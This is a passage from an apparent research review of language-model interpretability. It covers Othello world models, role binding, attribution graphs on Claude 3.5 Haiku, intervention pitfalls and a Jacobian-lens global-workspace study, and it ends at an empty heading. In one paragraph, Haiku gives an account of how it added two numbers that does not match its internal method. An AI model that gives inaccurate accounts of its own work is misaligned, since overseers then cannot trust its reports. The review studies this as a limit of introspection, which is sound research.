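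To test the Othello networks, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network bases its predictions on the board, it should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards. The scores in the first two rows below run from 0, no better than an uninformative guess, to 1. The other rows show accuracy on new tasks that depend on the board.

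| Test of the transformer | Trained on Othello first | Not trained on Othello first |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same label | 0.703 | 0.708 |
| Different boards, different labels | 0.624 | 0.843 |
| Which colour has more tiles? | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| Does black have more tiles in the top half or the bottom? | 96.5% | 85.5% |
| Does black have more tiles along the edges? | 99.6% | 96.7% |

Going by the first two rows, learning Othello gave the network no tendency to organise new tasks around the board. It clearly learned something about the board, though, because it did much better at counting tiles. Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason for the low scores: the network was more likely to give two different boards the same label if they allowed the same next moves. Its original training had only required it to get the moves right. When the researchers then trained one type of network to draw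 the whole board, it often drew a wrong board with the right legal moves.

These results are compatible with the earlier interventions. Othello-GPT can use a record of individual squares to choose its moves without treating the whole board as a unit when it learns something new. It may also keep information about the order of the moves, which further training could pick up. But the results do count against assuming that a network has learned a compact set of laws that it will apply to any problem because it predicts well, or even because the board can be decoded from its activations.

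### Who bit whom

Besides the particular facts discussed so far, language requires a model to represent how things relate to each other. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a model that simply added up a vector for each word would get the same total for both. Cognitive scientists call the problem of representing these relations the binding problem.

In 1987 Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product representation. Each word (the filler) has a vector, and so does each position it can occupy (the role). To bind a filler to a role, you multiply every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid of numbers, and then you add the grids together. Suppose "dog" is (1, 2), "man" is (3, 1), the biter is (1, 0) and the bitten is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "the dog bit the man" becomes

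$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For "the man bit the dog", the columns swap. Adding the word vectors would give (4, 3) for both sentences, but the grid shows who did the biting. Multiplying the grid for "the dog bit the man" by the vector for the biter role returns the first column, (1, 2), which is "dog".

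Developers of mainstream language models don't build this scheme into them. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether models arrive at something like it in training. Their method, DISCOVER, starts with a guess about the fillers and roles in an input. It then looks for the vectors that bring the formula

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

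as close as possible to the model's real activations. Here $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the filler and role vectors, and $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the result so that it fits the model's own layout. The researchers then replace the real activations with the output of the formula and see whether the model still gives the right answer.

Most of the language-model work used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. The researchers replaced its activations at every layer for the whole input except fixed wording. With suitable roles, accuracy fell by less than 2.4 percentage points on every task. The formula did worse when it gave all words the same role.

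The formula also allows precise edits. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then responded as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective this way worked 98% of the time, and the average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%. Moving a word usually required editing the representations at other words too, so the sentence's structure seems to be represented across several words.

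To test whether the model stores "dog as subject" and "dog as object" as unrelated items, McCoy and colleagues left some pairings of word and role out of the examples used to fit the formula. If the pairings were unrelated, the formula could only guess where the unfamiliar ones went, with a one-in-six chance of getting three words all right. It did much better than that on every task except arithmetic.

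The method has important limits. The researchers choose the roles, and the method doesn't explain how the model computes these vectors. A good fit also doesn't prove that the model contains everything in the formula. The left-out pairings were also in the model's own training data. McCoy and colleagues mention earlier networks that were trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject and often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that a network may develop orderly representations only for combinations in its training data.

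If tensor products describe these models well, they may also explain why simpler interpretability methods work. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) shows that linear probes and several other methods can be derived from tensor products.

### Comparing models with brains

*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, eLife, October 2026) seems to point the other way. The researchers scanned 30 people while they read 108 sentences. Many used nearly the same words in different roles, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

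The researchers measured how similar the brain activity was for each pair of sentences, then how similar a model's vectors were for the same pair. A positive correlation means that pairs with more similar brain activity tend to have more similar vectors. The table covers the 918 pairs that share many words and includes a comparison with similarity ratings from a separate group of people.

| How sentences are represented | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
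|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of concepts and relations | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word vectors for each role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

Transformers matched the brain better than a method that ignores word order, but worse than the two that mark roles explicitly. The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as more alike than the brain did. Earlier studies had found a much closer match between transformers and the brain. According to *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026), most of those studies used natural stories, in which sentences with different meanings also contain different words, so a model could match the brain through vocabulary alone.

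The brain results need some caution because all the correlations are small. People's own similarity ratings barely correlated with brain activity on these pairs, so the scans are not a simple measure of what a sentence means to someone. The method that best matched the brain data also relied on GPT-4 to label the roles, which GPT-4 could hardly have done without some grasp of who did what to whom. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences were, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any method in the table.

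The eLife and DISCOVER findings mostly don't conflict, because the eLife study compares whole vectors, while DISCOVER looks for role information within them. Suppose a model represents our two sentences as (10, 10, 1) and (10, 10, −1), where only the last number depends on who bit whom. The cosine of the angle between the vectors, the usual measure of similarity, is 0.99, so they look almost identical. But a later layer could read the last number perfectly. Fodor and colleagues stress that their results don't show that transformers fail to represent roles.

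*Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The models represented "The lawyer saved the author" as more similar to "The author saved the lawyer" than to "The author was saved by the lawyer", while people judged the opposite. But some of the models' attention components reliably distinguished who did what to whom, whatever the grammar of the sentence.

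Denning and colleagues found little evidence of these roles anywhere in the residual stream, but McCoy and colleagues made their successful edits there. This disagreement may be partly due to differences in the models' age and training, and partly to the kind of role studied. McCoy and colleagues edited grammatical positions such as subject and object, and the subject isn't always the one acting. In "The author was saved by the lawyer", the subject is the person who gets saved. Their results show that GPT-OSS can bind words to positions in a sentence, but not yet that it represents the rescuer the same way in active and passive sentences.

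Similarity to the brain is also a poor test of cognition. Murphy (2026) argues in *No country for old linguists* that a match between a model and the brain doesn't by itself show that they share a mechanism. By the same reasoning, a model that doesn't match the brain could still have a mechanism of its own.

### Separating a world model from a collection of shortcuts

A world model here means a record of a situation that a network can use for many tasks. A network might give equally good answers by using a separate shortcut for each task, so the most direct test is to edit the record once and check whether the answers to several tasks change. Researchers could train a network to predict legal Othello moves, count each colour's tiles and say which player has more tiles along the edges. They would find the vector for one square using only the move task, then use it to flip that square's tile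 in the network's activations. If all three tasks use the same representation of the board, the predicted moves should fit the new position, one colour's count should rise by one while the other's falls by one, and the edge result should change only if the tile is on an edge. If only the moves changed, the network would probably have separate shortcuts.

The same design would work for stories. Researchers would edit a chat model's record of where the cat is, then ask the model where the cat is, whether the basket is empty and what John will find in the box. The answers should all fit the new location, while answers about the rest of the story should stay the same. Random edits of the same size would serve as a control.

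Mistakes that a network makes without being edited would be a useful second source of evidence. When it outputs an illegal move, its internal board may show a position in which that move would be legal. If this happened much more often than chance, the network would be misrepresenting the position, because its moves would be based on a false record. If the internal board were usually correct when the network made a mistake, something other than that board would have to determine the moves.

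Researchers could also test whether shortcuts come from the training task by training one network on Othello moves alone and another on the same games with occasional questions that require knowledge of the whole board. If only the second passed Vafa and colleagues' tests, the first network's partial record of the board would reflect what its training required, not a limit on what such networks can learn. Models trained on ordinary text have to make many kinds of prediction about the same situation, so their training may be closer to the second case, but nobody has shown this.

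The missing experiment on roles would withhold some combinations of noun and role from the model's training. Researchers would train a model on text in which certain nouns always name the one who acts, then test it on sentences in which those nouns name the one acted upon. They would also learn the vector for the one who acts from active sentences and use it to edit the model's activations on passive ones. If both tests succeeded, the model would have a general code for who did what to whom. Researchers could then compare only that part of its activations with the brain scans. A good match would mean that models and brains organise roles in similar ways but give them different weight.

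## Can the steps of a model's reasoning be traced inside it?

A model may represent everything a question mentions and still answer by a shortcut. Cognition in the working sense also requires a procedure that leads from one representation to the next, and researchers can look for one by tracing how the network produces a single answer. In a good test case, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has to finish the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku answers "Austin".

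A person who hadn't memorised the answer would think of Texas first and then of its capital. Haiku may do the same within one forward pass, without writing anything down. But "Dallas" and "Austin" often appear together in text, so Haiku could also go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin".

### Patching one activation

Researchers can also use activation patching here, the method that turned "Berlin" into "Paris". Replacing Dallas with Oakland in the sentence changes the correct answer from Austin to Sacramento. Researchers run the model on both sentences, record its scores for the two capitals each time, and save the activations from the Oakland run. They then run the Dallas sentence again, replacing the activation at one layer and one word with the saved one.

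The researcher then measures how far the answer has moved. Let $D$ be the score of "Sacramento" minus the score of "Austin", before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The normalised effect is

$$E = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{Dallas}}}{D_{\text{Oakland}} - D_{\text{Dallas}}}$$

$E$ is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the model now prefers Sacramento as strongly as it did in the Oakland run. Suppose $D$ is −4 for Dallas, 6 for Oakland and 3.5 after the patch. Then $E$ is 7.5 / 10, or 0.75. Dividing by the full difference between the Dallas and Oakland runs makes $E$ comparable across questions on which the model is more or less confident.

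Millière and Buckner connect such experiments to a philosophical account of causation, in which one thing directly causes another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second. But a high $E$ isn't always informative. A patch at the word "Dallas" in the first layer just changes the name of the city, and a patch at the last word in the last layer just changes the answer. Even a patch in the middle may carry over "Oakland" as well as "California". To test for the Texas step, the researcher has to change the state without changing the city.

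### Building an attribution graph

Individual neurons are usually too coarse for this, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward parts using features, which are artificial neurons that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. At layer $\ell$ it computes

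$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score, and JumpReLU sets the score to zero unless it passes a threshold. Each active feature, at this layer or an earlier one, contributes a vector through $W_{\text{dec}}$. The sum, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, should match the real feed-forward part's output. Training penalises mismatches and the use of many features at once. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. People label a feature mainly by reading the texts that activate it.

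These features take the place of the feed-forward parts in a replacement model. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms that make up the difference from the real activations, and they hold attention fixed as it was in the original run. The replacement then gives exactly the original output, and the direct influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ becomes a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

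where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly it pushes $t$ up or down. An attribution graph shows the features and these links, traced back from the answer. The researchers remove the least influential features, which typically leaves a tenth of them and 80% of the explained behaviour, and group related ones by hand under labels such as "Texas".

No single figure measures how much the graphs miss. In Haiku, the features failed to reproduce about 22% of the feed-forward output by one standard measure of error. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the answer came from the input words, and the rest came from error terms that nobody can interpret. Without error terms, the best replacement for a smaller 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original for half the prompts in a set that excluded the easiest ones.

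The graphs also leave out why attention moves information from one word to another. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later has the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the name came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Another graph was meant to show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, but it left that step out.

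### Capitals, rhymes and sums

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Haiku. For the Dallas sentence, one path led from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and another from "capital" to features that promote the names of capitals. The two paths met at features promoting "Austin". The graph also showed a direct shortcut, so Haiku seems to have used both possible routes at once.

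The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital produced answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from the Oakland sentence, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This swap is the best evidence for a middle step, because damage to the network could stop it from answering "Austin" for many reasons but would be unlikely to make it answer "Sacramento". The California features might promote "Sacramento" in any sentence, but the effect of suppressing the features for naming a capital suggests that the answer also depended on the question.

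In another experiment, Haiku completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, although a model that writes one token at a time could wait until the last word to choose a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the wording in the middle of the line changed to suit "habit". Changing the same features at other positions had no effect on the final word.

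They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the next line with the inserted word 70% of the time. One line counted as a "rabbit" success ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the features carry the animal's meaning as well as the word. This is convincing evidence that something at the line break can determine how the next line ends. It is less clear how often Haiku plans without this intervention, since they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

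To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one set of paths to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out its last digit. The second set used features that act like entries in an addition table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Combining an estimate of about 92 with a last digit of 5 gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, however, Haiku described the method taught at school, carrying the one. This mismatch bears on whether models can report their own thinking.

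Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last digit but left the estimate mostly intact. Haiku answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues mention this failure and warn against reading too much into the numbers. The interventions support the idea that Haiku uses two partly separate paths, but they don't provide a way to predict each wrong answer.

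Haiku also used the table entries in prompts that weren't about arithmetic. In one, it had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, and the same entry for 6 plus 9 helped produce 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 plus 9, the prediction became 1998. Haiku's addition is therefore better described as an unfamiliar method built from small memorised parts that it can use in many settings than as a patchwork of tricks tied to particular wordings.

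All these cases come from one model, and Lindsey and colleagues chose them because the graphs were informative. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### How far the findings extend

The Dallas sentence relies on two famous facts, which leaves open whether models can combine facts that rarely appear together. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, tested this by removing questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) went further by training GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3 8B on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. A model may therefore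 know two facts without having them in a form it can combine in a single forward pass.

Later models do better on real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* used questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) When models had to answer immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, outperforming its successor, Opus 4.5. These scores suggest that silent multi-step reasoning is not rare but is unreliable. They can't show how the models reached their answers, which Anthropic has since studied with the Jacobian lens as part of its work on a shared workspace.

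Other work supports the account of addition. It fits the many small rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. Ameisen and colleagues also note that Kantamneni and Tegmark found representations of a number's size and of its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Haiku's two sets of paths compute roughly the same two things. These methods start from neurons, features and representations, so their agreement is better evidence than another graph from the same tool would be.

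### Changes the model would never make itself

Researchers who alter a model's activations assume that the effects show how the model normally works. But Grant, Han and colleagues showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. This may be harmless, or it may activate a pathway that the model otherwise never uses, which then produces the expected answer. The tests on Haiku are open to this objection. For example, to change the model's answer from an antonym to a synonym, the researchers had to make the synonym features six times as active as in an ordinary prompt.

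Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the problem measurable by planting such pathways. They added units to four open-weight models, including Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. These units stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary answers didn't change. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions and switched the planted pathways off to see which successes depended on them.

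Measuring how unusual the altered activation looked did little to identify interventions that succeeded through the wrong pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to look more natural than the others. A check on later neurons worked better. It forces them to stay within the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. When individual neurons left their usual range, this check identified wrong-pathway interventions with scores of 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did much worse when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

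The same check found almost no such problem in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, a method that searches for a direction to swap was barred from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. About 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement then depended on unusual activity. Ordinary patching may therefore be fairly safe, while a search that rewards any route to the right answer is more likely to find one the model doesn't normally use.

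### Features that depend on the tool

The number of steps in a graph is a poor measure of the number of steps in the model, because it depends partly on the replacement network used to produce the graph. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completed the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with two kinds of replacement network. One used a separate set of features for each layer, and its graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The other let features write to many layers at once, which collapsed that path into features at the first layer.

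Features also became narrower as the replacement grew. The researchers took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Putting several narrow features into one "Texas" group makes a graph readable, but the group is then partly the researcher's choice.

In their favour, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. The graphs also predicted fairly well which features would affect which others when changed, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But when the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the real model, the results grew further apart with every layer. They also usually tried an intervention at several layers and reported only the largest effect, so a success is less surprising than it looks.

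### When almost any algorithm fits

Suppose a researcher has a full hypothesis, in which the algorithm finds the state and then looks up its capital. The theory of causal abstraction sets out what it would take for a network to implement it. In the version used by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the condition is

$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(N_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

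where $N$ is the network, $A$ the algorithm, $i$ a change to the network and $\omega(i)$ the matching change to the algorithm. The function $\tau$ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as making the matching change in the algorithm. If setting the state to California gives "Sacramento" in the algorithm, it has to do so in the network.

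Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's steps can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task can be matched to every network that performs it. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. A flexible enough translation can then identify the input from its activation and substitute whatever new activation makes the later layers produce the required answer. The match therefore comes from the translation and gives no information about the network.

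In an experiment with sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk, a flexible translation matched a simple algorithm to Pythia language models with 100% accuracy, even when the models had random weights and so had learned nothing.

A complex translation between a model's internal activity and a proposed set of reasoning steps may find steps that the model doesn't take. The simplest remedy is to restrict the translation. Many researchers allow only rotations, which re-express the activity in different coordinates but can't compute much. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear translations approached a perfect match only once the model had been trained and could do the task. There is good evidence, however, that networks store some information in ways that no rotation can isolate, so simple translations may miss real steps.

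A better safeguard is to test the match on new material. The translation's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names it had never seen. Geiger and colleagues also argue that these questions are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. A translation that memorises its examples cannot predict what will happen with a new name. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even a perfect match doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is represented.

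*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the translation can still go wrong when it is restricted to being linear. Suppose a model's state has two numbers. The first is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the model doesn't use it to choose the verb. The model writes "are" if the second is positive and "is" if it is negative. "The man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), so both correctly get "is". An experiment then swaps the two sentences' values along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The state for "the man" becomes (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". Gender appears to control the verb, even though it doesn't in this model.

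The researchers found such a false connection in Pythia-1B, then tested a more plausible claim, that Llama 3.1 8B carries the one when it adds. For 27 + 64, switching off the carry should turn 91 into 81. They hadn't found a carry using rotations alone, but with a linear translation, they found a place where such swaps worked. Yet removing that part of the activation only lowered the model's arithmetic accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. The same method could also make the model add or subtract numbers other than ten, which a real carry shouldn't do. Llama may still carry somewhere else, and networks can compensate for a missing part, but the swaps are no longer evidence that it carries.

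### Predictions to make before the experiment

Some improvements are technical. Ameisen and colleagues want to include the causes of attention in their graphs and to train replacement models that respond to changes as the original model does. Grant and colleagues propose a training penalty that keeps altered activations closer to natural ones. Liu and Chen applied a similar penalty to later layers of GPT-2, and the share of successes that ran mainly through planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty didn't help when they prevented the search from using the directions that carried the real signal.

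Sutter and colleagues' study of parasite features adds two checks that any trace should pass. Removing the supposed step should damage the ability, and the model's ordinary activations should already lie in the region that produces the answers the model normally gives. The false gender example fails the second check, because the model normally follows "the woman" with "is".

To test the capital-finding procedure convincingly, researchers would choose several hundred questions at random, whether or not their graphs were easy to read. They would locate the "state" step using some states and wordings, fix the layer and strength of the intervention, and write down their predictions for the rest. Replacing the model's Texas features with California features should change its answers about the state's capital and largest city, but not about the river Dallas stands on. The altered values should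 stay within the range found in ordinary runs. When the model names a wrong capital without intervention, its state features should usually be those of the wrong state. The researchers would also run the test on an untrained network, where it should fail, and repeat it with a second tool.

Some of the questions should involve places that don't exist. The prompt could say that a town called Velmora is in Oregon and then ask for the capital of the state containing Velmora. No text links Velmora to Salem, so the model can't rely on a learned association between them. If it answers "Salem", its activations should represent Oregon before Salem, and replacing Oregon with Texas in those activations should change the answer to "Austin". If the swap worked only for the real cities used to find the state step, the researchers would have found a set of associations. If it also worked for invented towns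 and states they had held back, they would have good evidence of a general procedure with an intermediate step.

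## Do models have a shared internal workspace like the one proposed for the brain?

If a model gets from Velmora to Salem by way of Oregon, the part that works out "Oregon" has to pass it to the part that finds capitals. For a question about the state's coastline, a different part would need "Oregon". A network could have a separate connection for each such pair of parts, but it would be simpler to store these results in one format that many parts can use.

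Global workspace theory holds that the brain does something similar. Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later worked out how neurons might implement it. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors for tasks such as recognising faces, parsing sentences and keeping the body upright. They work in parallel, largely cut off from one another. Their outputs compete to enter a shared workspace, which holds very little at a time and broadcasts its contents to all the processors. You can then describe that information, reason with it and apply it to a new task, while the rest of the processing goes on without your noticing.

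In *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026) rated GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek against six signs of a shared internal workspace and found at most partial evidence. Six months later, in July, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported much more direct evidence from inside Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic also published outside experts' responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

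Baars's theory is about consciousness, which this report's working definition of cognition excludes. In 1995 Ned Block distinguished access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, speech and action, from phenomenal consciousness, what it feels like to be in some state. Gurnee and colleagues claim only to have found something like access consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question of feeling to disappear once scientists understand access well enough. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Eleos AI Research, remain highly uncertain whether models feel anything.

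### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put the contents of the workspace into words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for internal states that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

A change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ alters the final residual stream at that position and at later ones. If the change is small enough, its effects are proportional to it, and a matrix called the Jacobian gives the proportions. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much the $i$th number in the final stream changes per unit of change in the $j$th number at layer $\ell$.

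The Jacobian for a single text mixes up two things. In a question about legs, pushing the activation towards "spider" makes "eight" more likely. In most other texts, it makes "spider" more likely. To keep the general tendency and wash out the local ones, the researchers averaged over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

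(In practice they usually stopped one layer short of the end, which gave slightly cleaner readings.) The matrix $J_\ell$ then stands in for all the remaining layers. To read an activation, you multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the rescaling and output matrix that the model uses for its real predictions:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell\,h_\ell)\big)$$

This gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are the words the activation makes the model more likely to say. The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$, so it ignores the effect of the remaining layers. It finds many of the same words but is less reliable in earlier layers.

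Each row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has numbers, so with enough of these vectors you could build any activation at all. The J-space is therefore not a separate compartment of the network. It is the set of activations that you can build from only a few J-lens vectors, with no negative weights:

$$\sum_{v \in S} c_v\, j_v, \qquad c_v \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

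where $j_v$ is the vector for token $v$ and $k$ is usually no more than 25. The J-space component of a real activation is the nearest point of this kind. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in Claude's activations, so most of what Claude represents lies elsewhere.

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, whatever the model's real depth. The readings are mostly noise up to about layer 38, and after about layer 92 they just show the next token. The claims about a workspace concern the layers in between.

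### Thinking of one thing while writing another

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the top word in the J-lens was "orange" at many layers. When Claude was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", although Claude copied the sentence without writing either number.

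This is good evidence that a model can compute one thing while it writes another, but weaker evidence that it controls what it thinks about. Mentioning the topic without any instruction increased its presence almost as much as telling Claude to concentrate on it. Telling Claude not to think about the topic made little difference either. But calling the topic irrelevant reduced its presence well below the level from mentioning it, so Claude has some control over what it thinks about.

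In longer calculations, the intermediate results appear in order. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The number 21 reached the top of the J-lens list at around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Patching activations at these depths confirmed that Claude was using the numbers there.

### Swapping a thought

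To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal first. "Spider" duly appeared in the J-lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then exchanged it for "ant". If $c_s$ and $c_a$ are the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the activation, the edited activation is

$$h' = h + (c_a - c_s)\,j_s + (c_s - c_a)\,j_a$$

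If the amounts of "spider" and "ant" are 5 and 1, for instance, the edit removes four units of "spider" and adds four of "ant". This swap changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new middle step 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "spider" vector might already contain some "eight", so the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. This worked only in later layers, typically about 17 layers further on. They also derived a vector for each middle step without using the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. Only 10–15% of the variation in these vectors lay in the J-space, but swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of trials, against 28% for the rest of the vector. When they swapped the rest while holding the J-space fixed, so that the swap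 couldn't influence it, the answer changed in only 6% of trials.

A workspace should also make the same content available for different purposes. The same edit, replacing "France" with "China", changed the capital, the language and the continent in Claude's answers. Swaps between countries gave the right new answer in 42 of 48 trials. Swaps between number words never did at normal strength, so either Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space or the J-lens has the wrong vectors for them.

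### What goes on without the workspace

If the J-space is like the human workspace, routine tasks shouldn't need it. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, Claude said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar for all eight passages.

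The Spanish continuation may have a simpler explanation. The swap covered the words of the instruction but not the passage itself, so Claude could still draw on the Spanish text directly. A similar experiment on line lengths avoids this problem because it applied the swap at every position. Claude can break lines at a regular width, which requires some record of how many characters it has written. While it did this, no count appeared in the J-lens, and a swap designed to turn any number in the forties into one in the sixties had no effect. When Claude was asked for the length of a line, the number was in its J-space, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from F to S. Claude evidently had the count all along and brought it into the J-space when the task required it.

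The researchers also tried removing the J-space's contents by deleting the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position in a band of layers, except those for words Claude was likely to say next. Under the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice exams, judging the sentiment of a text and finding answers in a passage. It fell sharply on summaries, analogies, translations and open trivia questions, where Sonnet 4.5 with these deletions did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5.

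This may not separate deliberate thought from automatic processing. Performance fell on open trivia questions, which need little reasoning, but not on multiple-choice exams. Most of the tasks that held up let the model pick from a few options or copy from a text, while most of the others require it to find its own words. Removing vectors that dispose a model to say things might do more harm to performance on the latter. But the removal hurt Claude's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps, which counts against this explanation because writing them out takes more words. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps held the intermediate results.

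### A replication on an open model

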